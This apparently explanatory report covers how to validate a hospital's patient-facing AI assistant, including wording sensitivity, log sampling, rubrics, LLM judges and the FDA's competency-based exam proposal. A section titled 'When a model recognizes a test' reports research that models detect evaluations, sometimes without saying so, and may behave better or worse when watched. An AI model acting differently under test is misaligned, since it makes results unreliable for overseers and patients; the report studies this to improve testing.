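Recent experiments suggest that it is only partly safe to assume that a model that answers one question well will also answer similar questions well. If the assumption were fully safe, testing would take much less work, because a validator could ask once about ibuprofen and a blood pressure tablet and count every other way of asking as covered.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, built 6,232 medical scenarios, many of them rewritten versions of the same cases. The rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient's language more colorful or more uncertain. Five older models judged whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test or referral, and ten physicians did the same for part of the set. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view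 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians themselves did. Its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the language was colorful.

Some of that fall may be reasonable, because a vivid description can make a patient sound sicker. So the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, while the physicians gained 0.8. A small drop doesn't necessarily mean a model is accurate. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points but had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

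Newer models show a smaller effect in a different kind of test. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment with a hopeful question ("Does it work?") and a doubtful one ("Does it not work?"). Across 6,614 pairs of questions, the two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. Asking the hopeful question twice gave matching conclusions 76.2% of the time, so the framing accounts for only about four points. In four-turn conversations where the patient kept pressing the same view, the gap grew to nearly eight points (78.4% against 70.7%). Replacing technical terms with plain language made no detectable difference, perhaps because the models had the same trial summaries either way.

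Average accuracy can hide how much a system's answers depend on the wording of the questions. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, rewording the questions left accuracy statistically unchanged but altered between 8% and 23% of the answers. Gains and losses apparently canceled out in the average, but that does not help a patient whose answer went from right to wrong.

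A single detail from the user can matter more than the wording of the prompt. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models what share of savings each of 800 real American households should put in stocks. The profiles came from a survey that had asked people twice, two years apart, how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41% had given a different answer the second time. The researchers swapped in the second answer and kept every other fact fixed. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when they sent an identical prompt twice. Three rewordings of the prompt changed the average swing by at most 2.5 points.

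Advice should change with a client's attitude to risk, so part of that change is correct. But a bank's validators would normally test with invented clients whose answers stay the same. They would find the advice consistent and would not learn how much it depends on a question that people answer differently from one occasion to the next.

Test cases for medical advice may need to include the opinions of family and friends. In the ChatGPT Health study, prompts in which family or friends played down the symptoms shifted the advice strongly toward less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect. A validator who tests only descriptions of symptoms would miss how the advice might change when a patient adds that their husband thinks it's just indigestion.

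People who write test questions tend to write better ones than users do. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, avoided this by asking about 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial guidance, which they then gave to GPT-5.2. The model recommended smaller stock holdings in response to prompts from women and from people who knew less about finance. About two-thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended holdings of diversified stock funds came from differences in what they wrote, and the rest from the model's response to the stated gender. Some of the weaknesses in the advice shrank when the researchers substituted their own structured prompt, which set out the person's finances and mentioned life cycle planning. A bank that tested only with prompts like that would overestimate the quality of the advice its customers get.

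The format of a test can matter as much as its content. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four emergency cases to six other models. With the original prompt, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses. When the same facts were in a patient's words and the models answered in free text, the figure was 50%. All of those responses still told the patient to be seen the same day, and some of the difference comes from how the researchers scored prose. On another asthma case, which the researchers wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. An exam format can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and the validator can't correct for the difference without testing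 both formats.

Innolitics reports that the FDA's August paper includes a robustness test that would cover paraphrases, the order of the information and long conversations. Such a test is worth running, mostly because the validator can use it to judge how far to trust each test case to represent similar inputs.

### When a model recognizes a test

Even a perfect sample of inputs predicts performance in use only if the system behaves the same way when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this a silent assumption of safety benchmarks. The assumption held for a regression like Epic's first sepsis model because the formula had no input that could indicate that it was being tested.

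Some language models can tell when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). However, Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who checked only for such remarks would therefore have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

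A model that recognizes a test doesn't always change its behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that when it does, it may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. Test results could therefore be too favorable or too harsh. A larger sample would not reduce this error, since the 3/*n* bound covers only chance variation in which cases are sampled.

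Most of this research concerns tests of safety and honesty, often in elaborate invented scenarios. A plain question about ibuprofen probably gives a model few signs that it is being tested. A model is more likely to recognize a test case that is tidy, dramatic or labeled with answer options. The hospital should therefore send its test cases through the same chat window patients use, with the same instructions, and in real patients' words wherever it can.

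### Sampling real conversations

Once patients are using the assistant, the hospital can draw conversations at random from its logs and ask clinicians to judge them. It can then estimate the failure rate, with a statistical upper bound, for the patients and months in the log. The main drawback is that patients have already received the answers by the time clinicians review them. The rate also depends on the mix of questions in the log, which may change.

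Before launch, the hospital could test the assistant on messages that patients have sent to its nurses. The FDA's ideas include testing on past patient inputs and shadow deployment, in which the system produces answers that don't affect care (Hall Render). Both use real patient messages, but only the opening message is a fair test, because the patient wrote the later ones in reply to a nurse and the assistant might have led the conversation elsewhere. Patients may also ask a machine things they would not ask a nurse. The failure rate is therefore sound for opening messages to nurses, and the hospital has to argue that the messages patients send the assistant will be similar.

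The hospital could avoid some of this problem by asking patients to write the questions they would put to an assistant, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with financial advice. This would give it far more natural test cases than its staff could invent. But patients filling in a survey are unlikely to be frightened by a symptom such as a tight chest at the time, so they will probably write too few urgent questions and word them too calmly.

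With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on easy questions. If 5% of conversations concern urgent symptoms, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and finding no failures in those 150 only bounds the failure rate at 2%. The hospital can instead sort the log into groups, or strata, by risk and sample the riskier ones more heavily. If it reviews 1,500 conversations from each of two groups and finds no failures, theAI's failure rate is bounded at 0.2% in both.

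The hospital can still estimate an overall failure rate with this approach if it samples at random within each group and weights each group's result by its share of actual use. If two groups have failure rates of 1% and 20% and make up 95% and 5% of use, the true overall rate is 1.95%, but an unweighted average of two equal samples gives 10.5%. The hospital should also keep a reasonable sample from the groups it considers safe, because some questions may be sorted into the wrong group. For example, the statin question that mentions a tight chest may land in the low-risk group, which reviewers check least often.

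### Adversarial tests and synthetic patients

In adversarial testing, people or other models try to make the system fail. A pharmacist might spend a week trying to get a children's dose out of the assistant, and succeed in 40 of 500 attempts. The pharmacist looked for weak points and concentrated on the approaches that worked, so the 8% success rate doesn't estimate how often parents will get a dose. If all 500 attempts had been unsuccessful, they still wouldn't justify an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample and a more inventive pharmacist might have found a way to get the dose.

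Adversarial tests are still the quickest way to find dangerous answers that are too rare to show up in a sample. If one conversation in 50,000 ends with the assistant telling someone to double their dose of a heart medicine, a hospital that samples 3,000 conversations would probably miss it, but a skilled tester might provoke it in a day. One confirmed case is enough to justify a fix, however rare the error is.

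Synthetic patients are usually language models that simulate patients. They can produce 30,000 conversations cheaply, including follow-up messages that respond to the assistant's answers, which old messages to nurses can't provide. The failure rate measured in these conversations is the rate for synthetic patients, and running more of them makes the estimate more precise without making the simulated patients more like real ones. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA asks how companies should account for differences between synthetic and real-world data, but nobody has a general answer.

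Rewording a test case can subtly change which answer is appropriate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 medical cases in patients' words, with instructions to add and remove nothing. A physician reviewed the rewrites and judged that 8 had changed the urgency or the content, including 4 that softened the signs of urgency. An assistant that gave calm advice on those 4 would have looked wrong, even though its advice was sensible for the text it was given.

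The hospital can check its synthetic patients by comparing them with real ones on the same task. If the assistant fails on 2% of real medicine questions and 2% of synthetic ones, and for similar reasons, the simulation is probably useful for comparing versions of the assistant on medicine questions. The hospital can't make this comparison for tasks that real patients haven't tried yet, which is where it would most like to rely on simulation. For those tasks, synthetic conversations are best treated as another way of finding failures.

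### Restricting what users can enter

The remaining option is to restrict the inputs. The FDA suggested in 2024 that controlling the types of inputs and outputs could let makers keep using existing quantitative tests. For drug interactions, the hospital could replace the chat box with two menus of medicines. A list of 500 medicines has 124,750 possible pairs, and a computer can check the assistant's answer for every one against a pharmacists' database, so the validator doesn't have to estimate coverage. The failure rate across all pairs still isn't the rate patients will encounter, because they look up some pairs far more often than others, but the validator could get reasonable weights from pharmacy records.

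Menus don't help a patient who can't name the medicine or wants to describe a strange feeling in one arm. A less drastic restriction is to keep the chat box open but have the assistant first ask a few fixed questions, such as the patient's age and whether they have kidney disease or chest pain. The answers then come in a known form, so the validator can vary them systematically. Bakshi and colleagues found that asking one clarifying question about risk cut the average swing in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected an earlier answer. The advice still changed when the client confirmed a real change. However, their clients followed a script and always gave the right correction, which a frightened patient may not do.

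## Scoring answers that have no single correct form

After the hospital collects the assistant's answers to its test questions, someone has to decide which are good enough. Validators can check a narrow model's predictions through outcomes analysis because the outcome eventually becomes known, as when a bank learns whether a borrower defaulted. Medical advice rarely has such an outcome to check it against, so validators have to rely on someone's judgment and then assess how good that judgment is.

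### What is missing when the output is advice

Suppose a patient who takes a blood pressure tablet asks an AI assistant about ibuprofen. The assistant replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that acetaminophen is usually a better choice for a headache, that an occasional dose of ibuprofen is unlikely to do harm, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist before taking it every day. Another reply could word much of this differently and be just as good. The four claims also differ in importance. A clumsy sentence about acetaminophen would do little harm, but the reassurance about an occasional dose could injure someone with kidney disease. The reply's worst fault is that the assistant never asked about the patient's kidneys.

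*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a validator who only checked whether each sentence was true would miss most of them.

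Outcomes may also become known late or never. Kidney damage from a month of ibuprofen may show up in next year's blood test, when nobody will connect it with a chat. The hospital can track a few outcomes, such as whether patients whom the assistant told to stay at home came to its emergency department within two days. This check is worth doing for chest pain, but it misses patients who went to another hospital or died at home. Builders of a credit scorecard have a similar gap when they see repayment records only for applicants the bank approved.

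### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should and should not contain, with points for each item. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations from OpenAI. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians across 60 countries contributed to it. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. Here is an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question, applied to two answers:

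| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking a pharmacist before regular use | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about kidney disease | 7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests acetaminophen | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the interaction in plain words | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says that any dose is safe | −10 | No | No |
| Score out of 27 | | 20 (74%) | 19 (70%) |

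Answer A scores higher even though it leaves out the question about kidneys. The hospital could give that question more points, but a long answer might still make up the lost points elsewhere. It would be safer to fail any answer that misses a critical item, whatever its total. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) applies a similar rule. It has five language models rate answers for seven kinds of harm, and classes an answer as critical if the median rating for any one kind reaches a threshold.

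Wu and colleagues designed their rubric to catch omissions. Eight language models proposed 17,278 possible actions for 100 cases, which the researchers condensed to 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could. Because the list existed before anyone graded an answer, missing actions were as easy to spot as wrong ones. The physicians had to make 12,747 ratings, so the hospital could probably build such a rubric for chest pain but not for everything patients ask.

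Rubrics break an overall impression into smaller questions, but experts still disagree about the answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous wording mattered more, with disagreement in 28.0% of those cases. Physicians disagreed about as often where the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%) as where there was no uncertainty (13.2%).

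The hospital could therefore reduce disagreement by writing test cases that state the patient's age, medicines and medical history. The reduction may be small, since the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some test cases still need to leave facts out, because the assistant has to learn to ask for them. For those cases, the rubric should specify which question the assistant ought to ask.

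OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work. Becker's reported in April 2026 (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*) that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. So neither score estimates how often a model or a physician is right in ordinary practice.

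The physicians' low score may also partly reflect how rubrics work. A doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and can lose points for it. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. That strictness is reasonable when the answer is for a patient at home, who may not infer the missing step.

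### Clinicians as graders

In blinded adjudication, clinicians grade answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, so their opinion of AI can't easily affect the grade. How consistently they grade depends on the item. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, three blinded raters scored 140 consent texts, half written by physicians and half by a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, their reliability ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across 13 items, and four items fell below the study's threshold of 0.70. Hall Render reports that under the approach in the FDA's August paper, companies would settle their rubrics, adjudicators and acceptance criteria before testing. A pilot would show the hospital which items its clinicians grade consistently enough to use as acceptance criteria.

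When bad answers are rare, raw agreement can make graders look more consistent than they are. If two clinicians each call a random 10% of answers unsafe, they will agree on about 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. If the clinicians instead agreed on 90% of answers, while still each calling 10% unsafe, their kappa would be 0.44, or (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82). In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judging whether answers were correct had an average kappa of 0.61.

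Because clinicians disagree and make mistakes, the FDA is considering comparing devices with clinicians as well as having clinicians grade them. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion that a device might match a panel of clinicians, whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

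Whether a device is compared with the median clinician or with the panel's consensus can decide whether it passes. Suppose five clinicians answer the same 200 questions and give 4, 6, 10, 16 and 30 dangerous answers. An assistant that gives 10 matches the median clinician. But it would probably fall well short of the panel's consensus, which would contain far fewer dangerous answers because three of the five clinicians would seldom make the same mistake. The hospital could use the panel to decide which answers are dangerous and the median to decide how many it will tolerate.

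Even then, the same number of errors can cause different amounts of harm. If the clinician and the assistant each make ten errors, the clinician's might be needless referrals while the assistant's might be missed heart attacks. The assistant may repeat its mistake for every patient who asks the same question. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with generalists or specialists. For this hospital, the most useful comparison is probably with the nurses who answer patients' messages now.

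But clinicians can't grade every answer. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* estimates that one model's answers to 40 written cases can fill 400 to 500 pages.

### How well LLM judges agree with clinicians

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It typically receives the question, the answer and a rubric item, and returns a verdict. It can grade thousands of answers overnight, so many medical benchmarks now use one.

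Judges do well on specific questions with explicit rules. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used real questions from patients around the time of surgery, which is close to the hospital's task. The judge sorted the AI's answers into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

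Other researchers also measured how well clinicians agreed with one another, which makes the judge's figure easier to interpret. They include Wu and colleagues, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, on answers to eye-care questions, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The figures below are all corrected for chance:

| Study | What the graders judged | Between clinicians | Judge with clinicians |
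|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whether advice included a listed action | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | How a chatbot handled suicide risk | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Completeness | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

The judges matched or beat the clinicians' agreement with one another on everything except completeness, a serious exception because omissions cause so many of the severe errors. High agreement doesn't show that a judge has better clinical judgment than a physician. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that judges may simply be more consistent.

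*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately. It cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped little. *Artificial Authority*, a review, similarly concludes that judges come close to clinicians on observable properties. Clinicians disagree with each other about subtler properties, such as harm and empathy, which limits how well anyone can check a judge on them.

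In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of German hospital documents. When a model replaced the experts in choosing the better of two texts, the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons. Showing the same two texts in the opposite order reversed between 17% and 34% of verdicts, depending on the model. The best judge found 90% of the clinically harmful content and the worst found 13%. Stronger models may do better, but with a range this wide, a hospital can't assume that its judge is as good as one in a published study.

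Agreement among several judges does not show that they are right. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, though the comparison covered only 50 answers.

### Whether the judge is independent

A model used as a judge may give higher scores to text like its own. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 gave its highest scores to messages GPT-4 had drafted. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also scored those messages above ones clinicians had drafted, so using another company's judge did not remove the bias. Blinded clinicians graded the messages differently. These models are old, and newer evidence is more reassuring about whether judges favor their own company's models. Wu and colleagues found that judges from Anthropic and Google gave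 OpenAI's models the highest ratings.

The FDA's August paper would require LLM judges, like human judges, to be independent of the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." The hospital therefore couldn't use a model from the same developer to grade its assistant. The jury in *No-Harm-Jury* would not qualify as it stands, because Ministral-14B wrote the answers and was also one of the five jurors.

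A judge model from another company can still share the assistant's mistakes, since language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. If both models learned the same outdated dose limit, the judge will approve a dangerous dose. A rubric that states the current limit would prevent this, but clinicians would still need to check some of the judge's verdicts.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

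Those checks also let the hospital correct the failure rate that the judge reports. For a judge, sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers it leaves unflagged. The flags include both real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

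true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of the assistant's answers. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%. In 10,000 conversations, the numbers would be:

| | Dangerous | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
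| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Three flags in five are false, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts were. The estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity is 92%, the estimated true rate is zero, because such a judge would flag 8% of answers even if every one were sound. If it is 97%, the estimated true rate is about 6.5%.

Clinicians would need to check about 750 sound answers to know the specificity well enough to estimate the 4% rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to estimate it to within 1 point, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. These figures cover only the uncertainty about specificity, which is the largest part of the total uncertainty. A random sample with 750 sound answers would also contain about 30 dangerous ones, enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity to within roughly 14 points.

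At that size, the hospital might do better without the formula. Clinicians who read those roughly 780 conversations could count the dangerous answers, which would give the failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other conversations would make the estimate less precise, because its false alarms outnumber the real failures. Lee and colleagues show that using a judge can beat human checking alone under some conditions, but this example doesn't meet them.

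This judge would be more useful for choosing which conversations clinicians read. They could read all 800 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the other 9,200. They would confirm 320 dangerous answers among the flagged conversations and find about nine in the random sample, which implies about 80 among all the unflagged ones. This method estimates the failure rate for the 10,000 conversations to within about half a percentage point, compared with about 0.8 points from reading 1,800 at random. It also gives the hospital about 330 failures to learn from instead of about 72, and it doesn't require knowing the judge's specificity in advance.

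*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows another weakness of the formula. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to check whether they had enough evidence before answering. Unsafe overconfident answers fell by nearly 25 points, from 49.3% to 24.7%, when scored by the main judge, but by 13 points when scored by a judge from another company. Blinded clinicians found that the main judge had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 55%.

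A judge with 55% specificity should flag at least 45% of any set of answers, but this one flagged only 24.7% under the new prompt. Its specificity must have been higher for those answers than for the ones the clinicians reviewed, and using 55% in the formula would give a negative failure rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. On biology questions, one judge was little better than chance at grading one model's answers and clearly better at grading another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can reverse which model appears more accurate. The hospital should therefore check its judge against clinicians again whenever it changes the assistant's model or instructions.

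### When the same question gets different answers

An unchanged assistant can answer a question well on one run and badly on the next. If it fails on 10% of runs of a test case, it will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A validator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed robustness test includes repeated runs.

The validator also has to decide what counts as passing. With five runs, this assistant would pass 59% of the time if every answer had to be safe, but more than 99.99% of the time if one safe answer were enough. The looser rule can make sense for code, where a programmer can try several versions and keep the one that works. A patient usually sees only one answer, so the hospital should require every run to be safe.

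Repeated runs can also show whether failures are concentrated in certain questions. A 2% failure rate could mean that the assistant always fails on 2% of questions, or that it fails 2% of the time on every question. One run per question would give about the same result either way. If the assistant always fails on the same questions, the hospital might be able to send those to a nurse, but if it fails occasionally on every question, there is no particular group to send.

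For a fixed number of runs, the hospital learns more about the overall failure rate by asking new questions than by repeating old ones. It should therefore save most of its repeats for the most dangerous cases, such as the patient with the tight chest. If 300 runs of that case produced no failures, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. The runs should use the same settings patients get, since a setting that reduces randomness would make the assistant look more consistent than it is. The judge's grades may also vary, so the validator should have it grade some answers more than once.

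### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

Small error rates add up when an agent carries out many steps. If the hospital lets the assistant renew prescriptions, it might have to identify the patient, find the prescription, check for allergies and interactions, look up the last kidney test, ask a pharmacist and send the order. If errors at each step are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is the per-step reliability multiplied by itself once for each step:

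| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |

Real errors are seldom independent. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record will get many later steps wrong too. When errors cluster, more sequences are error-free than the table suggests for the same average reliability per step. Agents can also notice a mistake and repair it. But a step that works 99% of the time in isolation may work less often late in a long task. Validators can't predict the combined effect by testing steps separately, so they have to run whole tasks.

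Scoring steps one by one can also hide the most serious failures. If the agent sends a prescription renewal, receives no confirmation and sends it again, each order looks correct on its own, but the patient gets twice the medicine. If the agent chooses the wrong drug but does the other 19 steps perfectly, it still scores 95%.

Checking only the final result isn't enough either. An agent that skips the allergy check will still produce a correct renewal for a patient with no allergies. The validator needs a log of what the agent read, which tools it used and in what order. Innolitics reports that the FDA's ideas for testing agents include checking whether they recognize tool errors and whether they stop for a person before taking an irreversible action. Both checks depend on what happened earlier in the task.

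In one respect, an agent is easier to score than a paragraph of advice. The hospital can run the renewals in a test copy of the pharmacy system, where a computer can compare the final record with the correct drug, dose and number of orders. This restores part of outcomes analysis without requiring a judge. But each renewal counts as one case, however many steps it contains, so 15 clean renewals of 20 steps each count as 15 cases, not 300.

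## Testing general competence instead of each task

Testing the hospital's assistant task by task is slow, and it misses patient requests that the testers didn't anticipate. Medicine already approves doctors whose future cases nobody can list in advance. Medical students pass exams that cover a small part of what doctors see, then treat patients under supervision before practicing on their own.

Some researchers want to approve clinical AI by testing broad abilities instead of every task, as in a clinician's training and licensing. The FDA borrowed part of this approach, called competency-based evaluation, for its August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is the boldest of the proposed fixes because the validator would infer most of what the AI can safely do from a limited exam.

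### Proposals to license software

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked whether it was time to license AI. The title plays on the term "software as a medical device", and they proposed regulating software more like a clinician when it does a clinician's work. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensure framework in JAMA in 2026. Patel, who used to lead the FDA's work on digital health, and Blumenthal wrote on the same theme in JAMA Health Forum.

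Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA summarized two recent studies as finding generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. According to the agency, the studies recommended regulation modeled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues argued that rules written for narrow, static products fit agents badly. They proposed that, in the short term, regulators use existing flexibility, such as choosing not to enforce some requirements. In the long term, an agent would gain autonomy in steps as it demonstrated safe performance, much as a trainee does.

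In a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software issues renewals in that class without review. If all 250 are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for similar requests. A supervisor who watches a medical resident handle 250 cases learns more than that, because the supervisor can ask the resident to explain their decisions and has a fair idea of what a person who got those cases right will do next.

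The FDA has a pilot too, called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. Limbic, the company with the AI therapy agent, is taking part, according to MedTech Dive. TEMPO resembles the supervised part of a doctor's training, but it has no equivalent of the licensing exam.

A license also gives a doctor a reason to be careful, because losing it means losing a livelihood. Withdrawing a model's license would punish its developer, who might have a successor ready to release. However, a developer can correct a mistake in every copy of a model at once, whereas disciplining one doctor doesn't correct others who make the same mistake.

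### The FDA's ten elements

The FDA's idea includes the exam from these proposals but not the license. The agency described it as "inspired at a high level" by how physicians are trained and evaluated. A product would remain a medical device with an intended use, and its maker would have to show that the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, passed the relevant tests. Evidence from clinical use would follow.

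Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover. A maker would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk. The examples in the last column are invented for the hospital's assistant.

| Group | Element | A possible test of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | A patient's indigestion turns into chest pain over six messages |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A worried parent keeps asking for a dose |
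| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | A patient asks about a treatment on which guidelines disagree |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A pregnant patient asks about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | A patient asks about ibuprofen without mentioning kidney disease |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with quantities | A patient types a blood glucose reading ten times too high |
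| Clinical proficiency | Communicating | A patient who reads poorly asks what "twice daily" means |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | The same question arrives 30 times in different words |
| Generalizability | Performance across subgroups | Patients describe the same symptom in several dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools safely | The pharmacy system returns an error during a renewal |

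The FDA has adapted the exam to the ways language models fail, which is a strength of its approach. Several of these tests would be unusual in a medical school, such as asking the same question 30 times or checking whether competence drops when a patient spells badly. Confident answers about contested or outdated information would also count as safety failures, not just gaps in knowledge.

The FDA's version is narrower than a medical license. An American state license generally lets a physician practice in any specialty, and hospitals and specialty boards then narrow what each doctor does. Under the FDA's idea, the assistant would need the last element only if the hospital let it take actions such as renewing prescriptions. The hospital would still have to describe how it planned to use the assistant, and a pass would support that use.

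### Why an exam works for doctors

A licensing exam tests a small sample of medicine. Suppose examiners choose 30 topics at random from everything patients might raise, and a candidate does well on all of them. With no other information, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of all topics that the candidate would handle badly. Asking a hundred questions on each topic instead of ten measures performance on those 30 topics more precisely but hardly changes the bound, because the number of topics is still 30.

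Examiners of doctors accept this because they have other information. The candidate has spent years in an accredited school, where other doctors watched them work, so the exam is a spot check on that training. Human skills also tend to go together, so a doctor who can manage a heart attack can almost certainly read a thermometer.

Testing general competence works reasonably well for doctors. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared the certification exam scores of newly trained American hospital doctors with their patients' outcomes. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' overall ratings of the same doctors during training showed no such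 link. But every doctor in the study had finished the same kind of training, so the study doesn't show whether exam scores would predict outcomes for candidates without that training.

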